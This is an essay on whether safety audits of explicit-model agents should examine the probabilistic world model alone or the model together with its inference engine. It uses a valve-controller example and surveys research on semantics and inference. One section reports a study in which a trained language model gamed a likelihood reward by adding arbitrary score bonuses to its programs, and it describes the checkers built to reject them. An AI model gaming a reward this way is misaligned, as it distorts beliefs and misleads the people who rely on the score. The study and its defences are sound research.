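# What a safety audit of an explicit-model agent should examine: the model alone, or the model with its inference engine

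## What is an explicit-model agent, and which parts of it could be audited?

An explicit-model agent is an AI system that keeps its knowledge of the world in a form people can read, usually a program or a chart of named variables, and uses separate software, called an inference engine, to reason with that knowledge. Most AI agents in use today don't have this division. A language model's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, and the same weights produce its conclusions and actions. Anyone auditing an explicit-model agent for safety has to decide whether to examine the readable model alone or together with its inference engine.

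### From an alarm to an action

A controller for an industrial valve is an example of an explicit-model agent small enough to describe in full. It can run the valve or hold it. The valve may have a hidden fault, and an alarm is an imperfect sign of one.

The *world model* lists the facts that matter and the probabilities that connect them. Here the *prior*, the probability of a fault before any reading arrives, is 0.01. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 0.05 if there is none. The *observations* are what the agent senses, in this case an alarm or silence. The model and observations together determine the *posterior*, the probability of each hidden fact given the observations. The *inference engine* is the algorithm and code that compute or approximate the posterior, along with their settings and compute limit.

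A posterior alone does not tell the controller what to do. For that it needs *utilities*, numbers for how good or bad each outcome is. Running a sound valve earns +1, running a faulty one costs 5,000, and holding earns 0 either way. The last part is the *action rule*. This controller takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities weighted by the posterior:

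$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_x p(x \mid y)\, U(a, x)$$

where $x$ is the hidden fact, $y$ the observation, $a$ an action and $U$ the utility.

Designers can write a world model in many notations, but the one that matters most here is the probabilistic program. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) follows earlier work in defining this as an ordinary program that can also draw random values from a distribution and condition on observed values. The valve model can be written as a probabilistic program in four lines.

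```
fault = sample(Bernoulli(0.01))
rate  = 0.9 if fault else 0.05
observe(Bernoulli(rate), alarm)
return fault
```

"Bernoulli" is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The first line draws a fault or no fault, the second looks up how often the alarm sounds in that case, and the third conditions on what the sensor reported. None of the four lines calculates a posterior. According to *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016), the program specifies a probability distribution implicitly, and inference computes an explicit representation of it. The program's *declared meaning* is the distribution that its text defines mathematically, whatever software later computes it. Whether a program really means that distribution or the answers its engine returns is a separate question.

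### The exact answer for the valve

For a model this small, Bayes' rule gives the posterior by hand. It divides the probability that a fault and the observation occur together by the total probability of the observation. After an alarm,

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.009}{0.0585} \approx 0.154$$

and after silence,

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.001}{0.9415} \approx 0.00106.$$

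Most alarms are false because sound valves are much more common than faulty ones. When there is no alarm, the chance of a fault falls to about a ninth of the prior.

| Reading | Chance of this reading | Posterior of a fault | Expected utility of running | Expected utility of holding | Exact agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.0585 | 0.154 | −768.38 | 0 | Hold |
| Silence | 0.9415 | 0.00106 | −4.31 | 0 | Hold |

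The most important entry is −4.31, the expected value of running after a silent reading. The controller then assigns a probability of almost 99.9% to the valve being sound, but it still holds because the possible loss of 5,000 outweighs the likely gain of 1: $0.99894 \times 1 - 0.00106213 \times 5000 \approx -4.31$. Running has a positive expected value only when the posterior probability of a fault is below 1 in 5,001, or about 0.0002. A second silent reading, if independent of the first, would lower the posterior to about 0.00011 and raise the expected value of running to +0.44, so the controller would run. Its decision therefore depends on the difference between two very small probabilities.

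An auditor can see every number used to make that decision. They can ask the manufacturer where the 0.01 came from, or whether 5,000 is a reasonable penalty for running a faulty valve, without knowing anything about the underlying software.

### Why the engine is a separate part

The valve has one hidden fact with two possible values, so the denominator of Bayes' rule is a sum of two terms. With thirty yes-or-no facts, the sum has more than a billion terms. In models with continuous quantities, the sum becomes an integral, which van de Meent and colleagues call intractable except in special cases where algebra gives the answer. Inference engines for realistic models mostly approximate, in three main ways.

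*Sampling* engines represent the posterior by a collection of random draws. The crudest method, rejection sampling, runs the program many times and discards every run that doesn't match the observations. Staton's lecture slides, *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, apply it to a poll that split 51 to 49. The program draws a vote share at random and simulates 100 voters. The engine runs it millions of times, and the side leading the poll wins the election in 58% of the runs that reproduce the poll result. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a more efficient family of methods, moves step by step from one candidate explanation to another. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) notes that MCMC samples are exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps, and that the method starts from scratch with each new set of data.

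*Variational* inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. The designer picks a family of such distributions, and the engine searches it for the member closest to the true posterior.

*Amortized* inference does most of its computation in advance. Engineers run the model forward to simulate many cases whose hidden facts they know, then train a neural network on them. The trained network can then return an approximate posterior for a new case almost immediately.

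All three can serve the same four-line program, which does not mention any of them.

### Systems of this kind in 2025 and 2026

In several recent systems, a language model writes the readable model. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, gave Llama-3.1-70B short stories about sports such as tug-of-war and canoe racing. For each story, Llama wrote a new probabilistic program that defined concepts such as strength and effort, and encoded the reported results as conditions and the questions as queries. A general-purpose rejection sampler then answered the queries using 1,000 samples, or 500 in the experiment with the most complex models, because sampling took so long. According to the paper, any other inference algorithm could have been used. The system has a model, observations and an inference engine, but it only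 answers questions. To become an agent, it would need utilities and an action rule.

POMDP Coder is the closest match to the valve controller. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces it and tests it on a walking robot that has to find an apple in a furnished room. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical form of a decision problem with hidden facts. A language model writes short programs for the starting situation, the effects of actions, the sensor readings and the reward. A separate sampling routine, called a particle filter, updates the posterior after each reading, and a separate planner picks the next action. One test problem closely resembles the valve problem: an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them, and before opening either it can listen for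 a hint that is right with probability 0.85.

The valve needs no planner, but an agent that must plan several moves ahead does, because it cannot compare every sequence of actions. The planner is an algorithm that searches among these sequences, with its own settings and time limit. This report counts the planner as part of the inference engine because it also uses the model to reason.

A larger group of agents has a world model written in ordinary code, often without any probabilities. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes this approach as increasingly prominent and says it is appealing because a language model can write the code, which then runs the same way every time. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model turned the rules of ten games into Python, and a standard tree search chose the moves. This system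 matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing directly, in nine of the ten games. For games with hidden information, such as card games, the language model also wrote the inference functions that guess the hidden state, so part of the inference engine was as new and as specific to the game as the model. These functions had to pass tests that their guesses were consistent with what the player had seen, but those tests cannot show that the functions make each guess with the right frequency.

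Other systems also model chance. CASSANDRA, by Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), models a simulated business using code for the predictable parts, such as the price of a new oven, and a Bayesian network (a chart of which uncertain quantities depend on which) for the rest, such as how many customers come in. A tree search plans inside the combined model, taking about an hour for each action. *One Life to Learn* (2025) builds its model from small laws written as programs in a probabilistic programming framework. Simulating competing strategies inside the model showed which was better.

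Some agents fit the definition only loosely. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, studied coding agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. With the language model gpt-5.6-sol, an agent that modeled each game as a Python program and checked the program against everything it had seen completed every public level. At the highest effort setting, so did an agent that only had to keep notes in prose. An auditor can read the Python program and the planning code, but the language model chooses each move and does not have to follow the plan. The auditor would therefore have to examine the language model too. The rest of the discussion concerns agents whose inference engine uses the explicit model to choose actions.

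*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with the same split between model and engine. Its world model generates theories, and its inference machine uses them to answer questions. It is meant to have no goals of its own, so it is not an agent, but it could serve as a guardrail that estimates the harm in another system's proposed actions.

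### What an audit is for

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of AI auditing. It focuses on the companies behind the most capable general-purpose systems, but its terms also apply to explicit-model agents. In its sense, an audit checks whether specific claims by the developer are true and evaluates systems and practices against a standard. The result should give outsiders justified confidence. It should also state its assumptions, and should no longer be relied on once they stop holding.

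Brundage and colleagues also describe the "abstraction error", in which an auditor examines one component, or a simplified version of the system, and wrongly treats that as enough to judge the whole. They use it to argue that auditors should examine entire organizations and not only AI models. The same error can occur on a much smaller scale with an explicit-model agent. Suppose the valve's manufacturer claims that the controller never runs the valve based on a single silent reading. What would an auditor have to examine to verify that?

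One answer is the *model view*, on which a safety audit should examine the model alone, interpreted by its declared meaning. The auditor assesses the exact posterior that the model defines and the actions that the utilities and action rule select given that posterior. On this view, the findings apply to any engine that runs the model. If an engine returns a different result, it has a defect that ordinary software testing, rather than the safety audit, should find.

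On the *pair view*, an audit should examine the model together with its inference engine at fixed settings. Its finding concerns the actions the two produce together, including the effects of approximation error, which is the gap between the engine's answer and the exact one. The finding covers only that combination, so it no longer applies if the algorithm changes or the compute budget shrinks, even if the model is unchanged.

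Both views include the utilities and the action rule in the audit, and both leave the auditor to find out whether the model is true of the world, for instance whether one valve in a hundred is faulty. They differ on whether the audit also includes the inference engine. With an exact engine, the manufacturer's claim about the valve is true on either view, since the expected utility of running, −4.31, is less than 0. But suppose the engine reported a fault probability of zero after silence, as one that relied on a small number of samples easily might. The expected utility of running would then be +1, and the controller would run the valve. The claim would be false on the pair view, while on the model view it would still pass the audit and the engineers would have a bug to fix.

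## Does a probabilistic program mean the distribution it defines or the answers its engine returns?

On the model view, the valve engine's wrong answer is a bug, which assumes that the four-line program has a meaning apart from what the engine returns. Computer scientists define the meaning of programs in two main ways. A *denotational semantics* assigns each program a mathematical object, which for a probabilistic program is its declared meaning. An *operational semantics* gives rules for executing the program one step at a time.

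### Adding up the runs

Staton, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics for probabilistic programming*, give both kinds of semantics for a small language. One of their examples comes to this:

```
x = sample(Bernoulli(0.25))
if x: score(5)
else: score(2)
return x
```

Every run starts with a weight of 1, and `score` multiplies that weight by a number. The `observe` line in the valve program is a special case of `score` that multiplies the weight by the probability of the reading. The program above has two possible runs.

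| Run | Probability | Score | Probability × score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is true | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| x is false | 0.75 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.55 |

The fourth column is an *unnormalized measure*: it gives each outcome a non-negative weight, but the weights don't have to add up to 1. Here they add up to 2.75. Dividing by that total gives the posterior in the last column. In general, if run $r$ has probability $p(r)$ and final weight $w(r)$, then for any set of outcomes $A$

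$$\mu(A) = \sum_{r \text{ ending in } A} p(r)\,w(r), \qquad P(A) = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(\text{all outcomes})}.$$

After an alarm, the valve's two weights are 0.009 and 0.0495. Bayes' rule divides each weight by their total, 0.0585. This works only if the total is neither zero nor infinite, and some programs don't meet that condition.

The definition also covers fragments of programs, so we can prove that two differently written programs mean the same thing. For example, scoring 7 and then 6.1 is equivalent to scoring 42.7. Staton and colleagues also prove a more useful equation, which shows that a program can turn its weighted runs into a posterior partway through, draw fresh values from it and continue without changing its meaning. Particle filters rely on that step.

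### Following the rules

The operational semantics for the same program describes a single run of a machine that works through the text. From the first line, the machine moves to "x is true" with probability 0.25 and to "x is false" with probability 0.75. If x is true, the next rule multiplies the run's weight by 5.

An *adequacy theorem* connects the two descriptions. Staton and colleagues prove that, for every program in their basic language, following the rules to the end produces pairs of a score and a result with exactly the probabilities that the denotational semantics assigns. They do this by showing that each step preserves the meaning of what remains and that every program finishes.

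This theorem establishes that two definitions of a language agree, but it does not establish how closely any inference engine follows them. The proof assumes that `norm`, the command that turns weighted runs into a posterior, produces the exact posterior in a single step, which engines for realistic models can't do.

Hur, Nori and colleagues (2015), in *A Provably Correct Sampler for Probabilistic Programs*, prove one result about what a program means and another about what their engine returns. Their operational semantics records every random value drawn in a run, along with its probability density, and they prove that averaging over all possible records gives exactly the program's denotational meaning. Their result about the engine, InferX, is weaker. InferX uses Metropolis–Hastings, a form of MCMC, and they prove that its averages approach the program's meaning as the number of samples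 goes to infinity. The theorem does not bound the error for any finite number of samples.

The valve model is small enough to show the difference. Suppose the alarm has sounded and a Metropolis–Hastings engine starts from "no fault". At each step it proposes switching to the other state, and accepts with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\text{weight of the proposed state}}{\text{weight of the current state}}\right).$$

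A move from "no fault" to "fault" therefore succeeds with probability 0.009/0.0495, or about 0.18, and a move back always succeeds. The engine never needs the total, 0.0585, so the method is practical even for models whose total nobody can compute.

| Steps taken | Probability that the engine's current state is "fault" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.149 |
| 3 | 0.155 |
| Limit | 0.154 |

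The program and its two semantics do not change from row to row. The engine gets close to the limit after three steps because it has only two states to visit. In a large model it may need many more steps, and the engineers usually have no exact answer to compare its output with.

### What makes an engine correct

Ścibior, Kammar and colleagues (2018), in *Denotational Validation of Higher-Order Bayesian Inference*, check inference algorithms directly against the declared meaning. They treat an algorithm as a chain of transformations. Each one takes some representation of the program, such as a tree of random choices or a population of weighted samples, and produces another. Every representation $a$ has a meaning $m(a)$, the unnormalized measure it stands for. A transformation $t$ is correct if it preserves that meaning:

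$$m(t(a)) = m(a).$$

The proof covers the building blocks of two common families of engines, MCMC and sequential Monte Carlo, which includes particle filters. In this scheme, every transformation is exact, and approximation enters only at the end, when the computer draws actual random numbers.

The valve engine's update passes this test. If the probability of being in the "fault" state is 0.154, one more step leaves it at $(1 - 0.154) \times 0.182 \approx 0.154$. If a programmer forgot the prior and compared only the alarm probabilities, 0.9 and 0.05, the engine would settle at a fault probability of 18/19, or about 0.95, and running it longer would not correct this. Ścibior and colleagues mention a real error of this type, in an early Metropolis–Hastings algorithm for probabilistic programs whose acceptance ratio was wrong.

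But the test does not measure accuracy. By this definition, a transformation that does nothing is correct, since it preserves the program's meaning. The theorem for sequential Monte Carlo holds for any number of samples, so an engine that uses one sample is as correct as an engine that uses a million. Ścibior and colleagues state that their criterion guarantees nothing about convergence or running time, which they leave to the algorithm's designer. For an auditor, "validated against the semantics" means that the engine has the right target distribution, not that it gets near that target before the controller must act.

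### A precedent in logic programming

A similar question arose in logic programming decades earlier. In *Algorithm = Logic + Control* (1979), Robert Kowalski divided an algorithm into logic, which is the knowledge it uses, and control, which is the strategy for using that knowledge. The logic determines what the algorithm means, while the control affects only its efficiency.

In Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, a programmer can write a rule that X is an ancestor of Y if X is an ancestor of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. The order of the two conditions doesn't matter logically, but Prolog tries them from left to right, so with the ancestor condition first it can call the same rule forever. Under Kowalski's formula, the two orderings would have the same logic but different control.

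The model view applies this division to probabilistic programs, so auditors would examine the logic and leave the control to the engineers. But I think the analogy fails at an important point.

A poor strategy can make a sound theorem prover run for too long or stop without an answer, but it can't make the prover return a false conclusion. An approximate inference engine has no such guarantee, so a poor strategy can make it return a wrong number on time, which the controller then acts on.

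### Beliefs as sampling propensities

The philosophical case for the operational view, that a program means the answers its engine returns, comes from work on human minds. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard (2015) proposes that a person's subjective probability for an event can be the tendency of their internal model to produce that event when it runs. He limits this account to everyday intuitive judgments and excludes cases such as a doctor working through the statistics on paper.

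His main example is a small neural network with five nodes, standing for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. Each node switches on or off at random, with odds that depend on which other nodes are on. If the window and lamp nodes stay on and the network runs for long enough, the chair node is on with probability 0.81. If the stove and sink nodes stay on instead, the probability is 0.24. The network defines 80 such conditional probabilities for 32 possible rooms, but it stores none of them, and they exist only as tendencies in its behavior.

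If an agent's beliefs are tendencies of this kind, an auditor who reads only the model has not examined them, which would favor the pair view. But the tendency can change with the number of steps the engine runs, so we have to specify which one counts as the belief. After an alarm, the valve engine's tendency to be in the "fault" state is 0.182 after one step and 0.154 in the long run. Icard generally means the tendency after enough steps, which for a correct engine is the posterior the program declares. On this reading, his proposal and the denotational semantics give the same number.

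Even when a sampler draws from the exact posterior, the agent's actions can depart from the program's declared meaning, because they also depend on the number of samples. Icard describes a decision rule in which the agent draws a fixed number of samples, adds up each action's utility across them and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the valve controller uses this rule after a silent reading, when the exact agent would always hold. A batch of 1,000 samples contains no faults about 35% of the time, and the controller then runs the valve. With 10,000 samples, it runs the valve about once in 3,500 silent readings.

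The main reply to the operational side is that an engine's answer can be wrong only relative to a declared meaning. Icard notes a version of this reply in Bayesian psychology, that a specification of the machine alone leaves out what function the machine is "attempting" to compute. If the program meant whatever its engine returned, the 0.182 that the valve engine returns after one step would be the agent's belief. Running the engine longer would change that belief, but nobody could say the change made it more accurate.

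A defender of the operational side could instead measure error against real outcomes. If 18% of valves that set off the alarm turn out to be faulty, then 0.182 is a good answer. This is a fair test of the whole agent, but it can hide two errors that cancel out. The model's answer of 0.154 is too low, and the engine, stopped after one step, happens to overshoot it by about the right amount. If engineers later gave the engine more time, its answer would move toward 0.154 and become less accurate, and only a comparison with the declared meaning would explain why.

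The reply succeeds as an argument about meaning. Even the pair view depends on the distribution the program defines, since approximation error is the difference between that distribution and the engine's answers. But the reply doesn't show that an audit can examine the model alone, because auditors can't predict the engine's answers from the distribution alone, even though they can judge the answers against it.

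### When the program includes its own inference strategy

So far the model and engine have been separate. In languages with *programmable inference*, such as Venture (2014) and Gen (2019), users can also write the inference strategy as code, choosing which variables to update, how to propose new values and how many times to repeat the process. A valve program in such a language might contain the four lines of the model followed by an instruction to take three Metropolis–Hastings steps. Someone auditing that program would be reading part of the engine as well as the model.

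Someone who takes a program to mean the distribution it defines can still separate model code from inference code by function. The lines that sample and observe define the distribution, and the lines that direct inference don't alter it. For example, raising the number of inference steps from three to three hundred doesn't change the distribution.

That separation is harder to rely on when the inference code computes something other than the posterior. Gen also offers optimization steps that search for a highly probable explanation instead of sampling from the posterior. After an alarm, the most probable state of the valve is "no fault", at 0.846. A controller that treated this state as certain would calculate an expected utility of +1 from running the valve, whereas the exact expected utility is −768. An auditor who read only the sampling and observing lines would miss this mistake, even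 though it would be visible in the source file.

### Observations with probability zero

A more basic difficulty for the model view is that some programs with continuous quantities have no clear declared meaning. If height can take any value in a range, the probability that a measurement is exactly 2 meters is zero, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Most languages therefore use probability densities, which are probabilities per unit, for example per meter. In most programs every run makes the same observations, so the units cancel.

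They don't always cancel. Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, gives an example in which only some runs make an observation:

```
h = sample(Normal(1.7, 0.5))
if sample(Bernoulli(0.5)):
    observe(Normal(h, 0.1), 2.0)
return h
```

The program draws a person's height in meters and then, with probability one half, observes a measurement of 2.0. When Jacobs ran it five times with 10,000 samples each, the average height was between 1.806 and 1.823 meters. He then rewrote the program in centimeters, and the averages fell to between 169.4 and 171.5 centimeters.

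More samples would not remove the discrepancy, because the two texts define different distributions under the density rule and the engine computes each one correctly. In meters, the runs with a measurement have an average weight of about 0.658, compared with 1 for the runs without one. They make up 40% of the total weight and raise the returned average to 1.81 m. In centimeters, their average weight is about 0.00658, so they make up less than 1% of the total and the returned average stays near 170.2 cm.

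According to Jacobs, strict conditioning gives a third answer. Half of all runs make no observation and are always kept, while the other half have zero chance of matching the measurement exactly. Only the runs without a measurement count, so the average should be 1.7 meters, as if the `observe` line weren't there.

Jacobs distinguishes two attitudes to such programs. A pragmatist sees a probabilistic program as a convenient way to write down weights, and blames the programmer if the weights make no sense. A purist wants every `observe` to be genuine conditioning. Jacobs sides with the purist but concedes that the problem is manageable, since programmers can avoid writing such programs. He proposes that each observation specify an interval around the measured value, which can then shrink toward zero width in a stated way.

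An interval of fixed width is often the more natural choice for a physical sensor. If a tape measure reads to the nearest centimeter, a reading of 200 has a probability of about 0.0066 whichever unit the program uses, and the average height is about 170.2 centimeters. The version in meters treats the tape measure as if it read only to the nearest meter.

Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, finds problems with both densities and limits. The dominant density approach, used by Gen, Pyro, Stan and PyMC, can fail even when the observation has a positive probability. In one of his examples, a fair coin decides whether a value is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1 or set to 0 or 1 by a second coin flip. The observed value is exactly 1. A continuous draw has zero probability of being exactly 1, so the value must have come from the second coin. The density rule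 gives that explanation a probability of only 1/3, because it compares a density of 1 with a probability of 1/2 as though they were the same kind of quantity.

He also shows that different statistical models can produce identical scores, so a program's text alone doesn't determine the inference problem. In his view, a program under the density rule is best understood as defining an unnormalized measure, which only sometimes coincides with a posterior.

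Saad proves that limits cannot produce a full conditional distribution. The zero-probability event has probability zero at every stage of the shrinking process, so its limit is zero, but a distribution conditioned on that event would have to give it probability 1. His alternative, called disintegration, defines the posteriors for all possible readings together and requires them to average back to the prior. The posterior for any single zero-probability reading remains arbitrary, but changing it doesn't affect the average. The work is mathematical and doesn't include a new language. *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (2023) is more restrictive and allows zero-probability observations only as direct comparisons involving random variables, like a reading from a tape measure.

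The valve controller avoids these problems because its alarm either sounds or doesn't, and both outcomes have positive probability. For an agent with continuous sensors, an auditor can't settle the program's declared meaning without knowing how the language interprets `observe` and sometimes which units the program uses. Those facts come from the language's definition and the program's text, so an auditor who takes the model view can account for them without examining the engine's algorithm or compute budget.

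## What is the case for auditing the model alone?

The first argument for auditing the model alone, and leaving the engine to software testers, is that the model is smaller. The valve's world model is four lines long, so a reviewer can question every line. A general-purpose inference engine is a large piece of numerical software that few safety reviewers could follow.

The model also holds the assumptions about the world. If it gives the probability of a faulty valve as 0.01 when one valve in fifty is faulty, the mistake is in that number, and the engine contains nothing about valves. Because the engine is general, specialists can check it once for many projects. This saves the most labor where programs are numerous and short-lived, as in the system by Wong and colleagues that writes a new program for every story.

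An inference engine that converges gets closer to the model's declared meaning the longer it runs. An audit of the model therefore describes what the agent approaches as computing power increases, and the findings still apply after a hardware upgrade.

Bengio and colleagues use similar reasoning in their design for a Scientist AI. They accept that its inference machine can be less interpretable than the theories it works with. They would train the inference machine on an objective with a single best solution, and argue that more compute makes it more likely to come close to that solution. On their account, the system would become safer with more compute, while current AI systems tend to become more prone to deception. They plan to use a neural network as the inference machine, which raises other problems.

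### A fault that a perfect engine would preserve

Suppose a programmer accidentally duplicates the `observe` line in the valve program, so it conditions on the same reading twice. After a silent reading, the weight of "fault" falls from 0.01 × 0.1 to 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, and the weight of "no fault" from 0.99 × 0.95 to 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95.

| Program | Posterior of a fault after silence | Expected utility of running | Exact agent's choice |
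|---|---|---|---|
| Observes the reading once | 0.00106 | −4.31 | Hold |
| Observes the reading twice | 0.00011 | +0.44 | Run |

The second program treats one sensor as two independent sensors that agree. The controller now runs the valve after a single silent reading, which its manufacturer said it would never do.

An exact engine returns 0.00011, as the model implies, so any test that compares the engine with the declared meaning will pass, and more computing time won't help. The fault is a duplicate line in the model's text, which a reader can find in a few seconds. The example shows that auditors can't skip the model, however good the engine is. It doesn't show that they can ignore the engine, because an auditor who examines both would also read the model and could find the line the same way.

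### What happens when training rewards a high score

People make this kind of mistake by accident. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that had an incentive to make the same mistake. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to write programs in PyMC, a widely used probabilistic programming library for Python. Each program had to explain the results of three coin flips given in the prompt.

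The reward was the logarithm of the program's *marginal likelihood*, which is the total that Bayes' rule divides by. For the valve program after an alarm, that total is 0.0585. Statisticians often compare models by marginal likelihood, since a model that gave the actual data a higher probability beforehand predicted it better. A sequential Monte Carlo engine with 500 samples estimated the total. At each training step the model wrote about 800 programs, and training made it more likely to write programs like those that scored above the average for their prompt.

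An honest program can't get a positive reward in this setup, because the probability of any sequence of flips is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. For example, suppose the program assigns equal probability to every bias of the coin. In three flips, all heads and all tails each have probability 1/4, and each of the six mixed sequences has probability 1/12, for a total of 1.

Yet 64 programs in the first training run and 42 in the second earned positive rewards, some of them reaching the cap of +20. Every program with a reward above +3 used `pm.Potential`, PyMC's version of the `score` command, to add an arbitrary bonus to its own total. The programs included several kinds of trick:

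| What the program does | Effect on its score | Effect on its conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a constant of about 9.21 | Multiplies the likelihood of every sequence by 10,000 | None |
| Adds 10 if the coin is nearly fair and subtracts 1,000 if it isn't | Large bonus for one belief | The coin is fair, whatever the flips |
| Adds a bonus that grows as the probability of heads shrinks | Can reach the cap | The coin almost never lands heads |
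| Sets the coin's bias from the flips before observing them | Gives all eight sequences probability 1, for a total of 8 | Each flip was certain to land as it did |

The constant bonus does harm when a developer or an automated system picks the highest-scoring model from several candidates. It would not change the actions of an agent that already had its model, because it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total. The second and third tricks would distort an agent's beliefs directly.

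It is less clear how strongly training encouraged these exploits. `pm.Potential` appeared in 4.6% of valid programs in the first run and 3.6% in the second, but fewer than 0.4% had positive rewards in either. The instructions listed `pm.Potential` among the permitted commands, and one of the exploits dates from step 0, before the reward could have taught the model much. For comparison, Karwowski and colleagues report that a rough classifier flagged 0.8% of programs from seven untrained models, but those seven do not include the model they trained.

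In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote regression programs in Stan, another probabilistic language. The best exploit added the squared prediction errors to the score, so the program scored higher the worse it fitted the data. Its reward was 1,842, compared with an average of about −3. But the model ended up repeating a small set of mostly correct programs. The experiment shows that a language model trained for reward finds exploits, but not that training makes it settle on them.

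### A definition that a checker can enforce

Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking without mentioning intentions or rewards. Let $Z(y)$ be the total weight a program assigns to data $y$. A program hacks the likelihood if, for at least one setting of its input parameters,

$$\int Z(y)\,dy \neq 1.$$

For yes-or-no data, the integral is a sum over the possible results. In an honest model, the probabilities of those results add up to 1. A program with any other total can't have come from a joint distribution over data and hidden facts.

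Observing one data point twice breaks this condition. If the program observes $y$ twice under a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1, the density appears squared:

$$\int \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(y-\mu)^2/2}\right)^2 dy = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int e^{-(y-\mu)^2}\,dy = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.28.$$

The total is too small here, so the duplication usually lowers the program's score. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same duplication gives a total of about 2.8 and raises the score for data near the mean, where the density exceeds 1. In the coin experiment, double observation could never raise the score under the ordinary coin-flip distribution, since squaring a probability makes it smaller. Only one high-scoring program observed its data twice. The duplication was harmless, and the program's reward came from the added bonus. The valve program with the duplicate line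 also violates the definition, because its total over the two possible readings is about 0.904.

Karwowski and colleagues then describe a restricted language in which no program can hack the likelihood. It has three rules:

- The program must observe each data point exactly once, and can't use it for anything else before then.
- The `score` command is unavailable.
- Programs can't add two densities together, because the sum of two distributions has a total of 2.

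The proof goes through the program piece by piece. Each observation contributes one factor, the probability of that data point given the earlier ones, and each factor integrates to 1. Nothing else can change the total, so the product integrates to 1.

With that guarantee, score becomes a sound guide to quality. If the real data have density $h$ and the program declares density $q$, the expected score is

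$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim h}[\log q(y)] = \int h(y)\log h(y)\,dy - \mathrm{KL}(h\,\|\,q).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the program. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $h$ and is zero only when the two match. A program can therefore raise its expected score only by describing the data better.

SafePyMC, one of two tools that apply these rules to real languages, inspects a PyMC model before inference and rejects it if it contains a `pm.Potential`, a custom density or observations that don't come from the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted one honest program. That test was easy because the exploits came from the highest scorers, and banning `pm.Potential` was enough to catch them. In a larger check of 37,339 programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 with positive rewards. No checker of this type can be complete, because Python lets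 a program alter almost anything while it runs.

SafeStan examines the text of Stan programs, whose stricter syntax allows stronger guarantees. A lighter version ran during training and penalized eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned `pm.Potential`. In a separate numerical audit, 11 of 961 programs from runs without any safeguard had the wrong total, compared with none of 218 from runs with the lighter version. At the unprotected rate, all 218 programs would have the right total by chance about 8% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

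The restrictions exclude some legitimate models. Of 1,163 published Stan models, 62% fit SafeStan unchanged or after mechanical edits, and Karwowski and colleagues project that two further changes would raise this to 79.5%. Many of the rest use constructions that are reasonable when the modeler has no reason to cheat.

SafeStan is an encouraging precedent for auditing the model alone, because it establishes a property of the model for all possible data without running an inference engine. But the property is modest, since a program can satisfy every SafeStan rule and still describe the world badly.

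### Programs that obey the rules and are still wrong

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, measured how often language models write such programs. They gave nine models plain descriptions of nine kinds of statistical task, with no hint about the right distribution, and collected 45 programs from each model. Most of the programs ran, but depending on the model, between 15% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 47% (GPT-4o-mini) of those that ran were statistically wrong, judged mainly by how well they predicted new data compared with a program known to be correct. Tests that only checked whether a program ran and returned finite numbers caught none of the wrong programs.

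A common mistake is to choose a distribution that can't produce the variation in the data. Suppose a plant averages four alarms a day. The Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts, has a variance equal to its mean, so it gives a day with 15 or more alarms a probability of about 1 in 50,000. If the alarms come in clusters and the daily count has a variance of 20, a better-suited distribution with the same mean gives such a day a probability of about 1 in 28. An agent using the Poisson model would treat a fairly ordinary bad day as practically impossible, even if its inference engine were exact.

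Xu and colleagues call such errors "code-invisible", because the program is a reasonable reading of its instructions and the fault appears only when the program is checked against the data. An auditor therefore has to test the model against data as well as read it. This is not an objection to auditing the model alone, since that audit already includes finding out whether the model is true of the world, but it makes the audit larger than the argument from four readable lines implies.

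A second experiment tested ways of catching the errors, using 200 faulty programs. Two of the methods look mainly for problems in the engine. Checking the sampler's warning signs caught 6% of the faults, and testing whether the engine recovers values simulated from the model caught 5%. Comparing the program's predictions with the observed data caught 56%, and testing its predictions on new data caught 59%. These figures show that a thorough test of the engine can miss a badly wrong model, but they don't show that engine errors are rare, because most of the faults were planted modeling errors.

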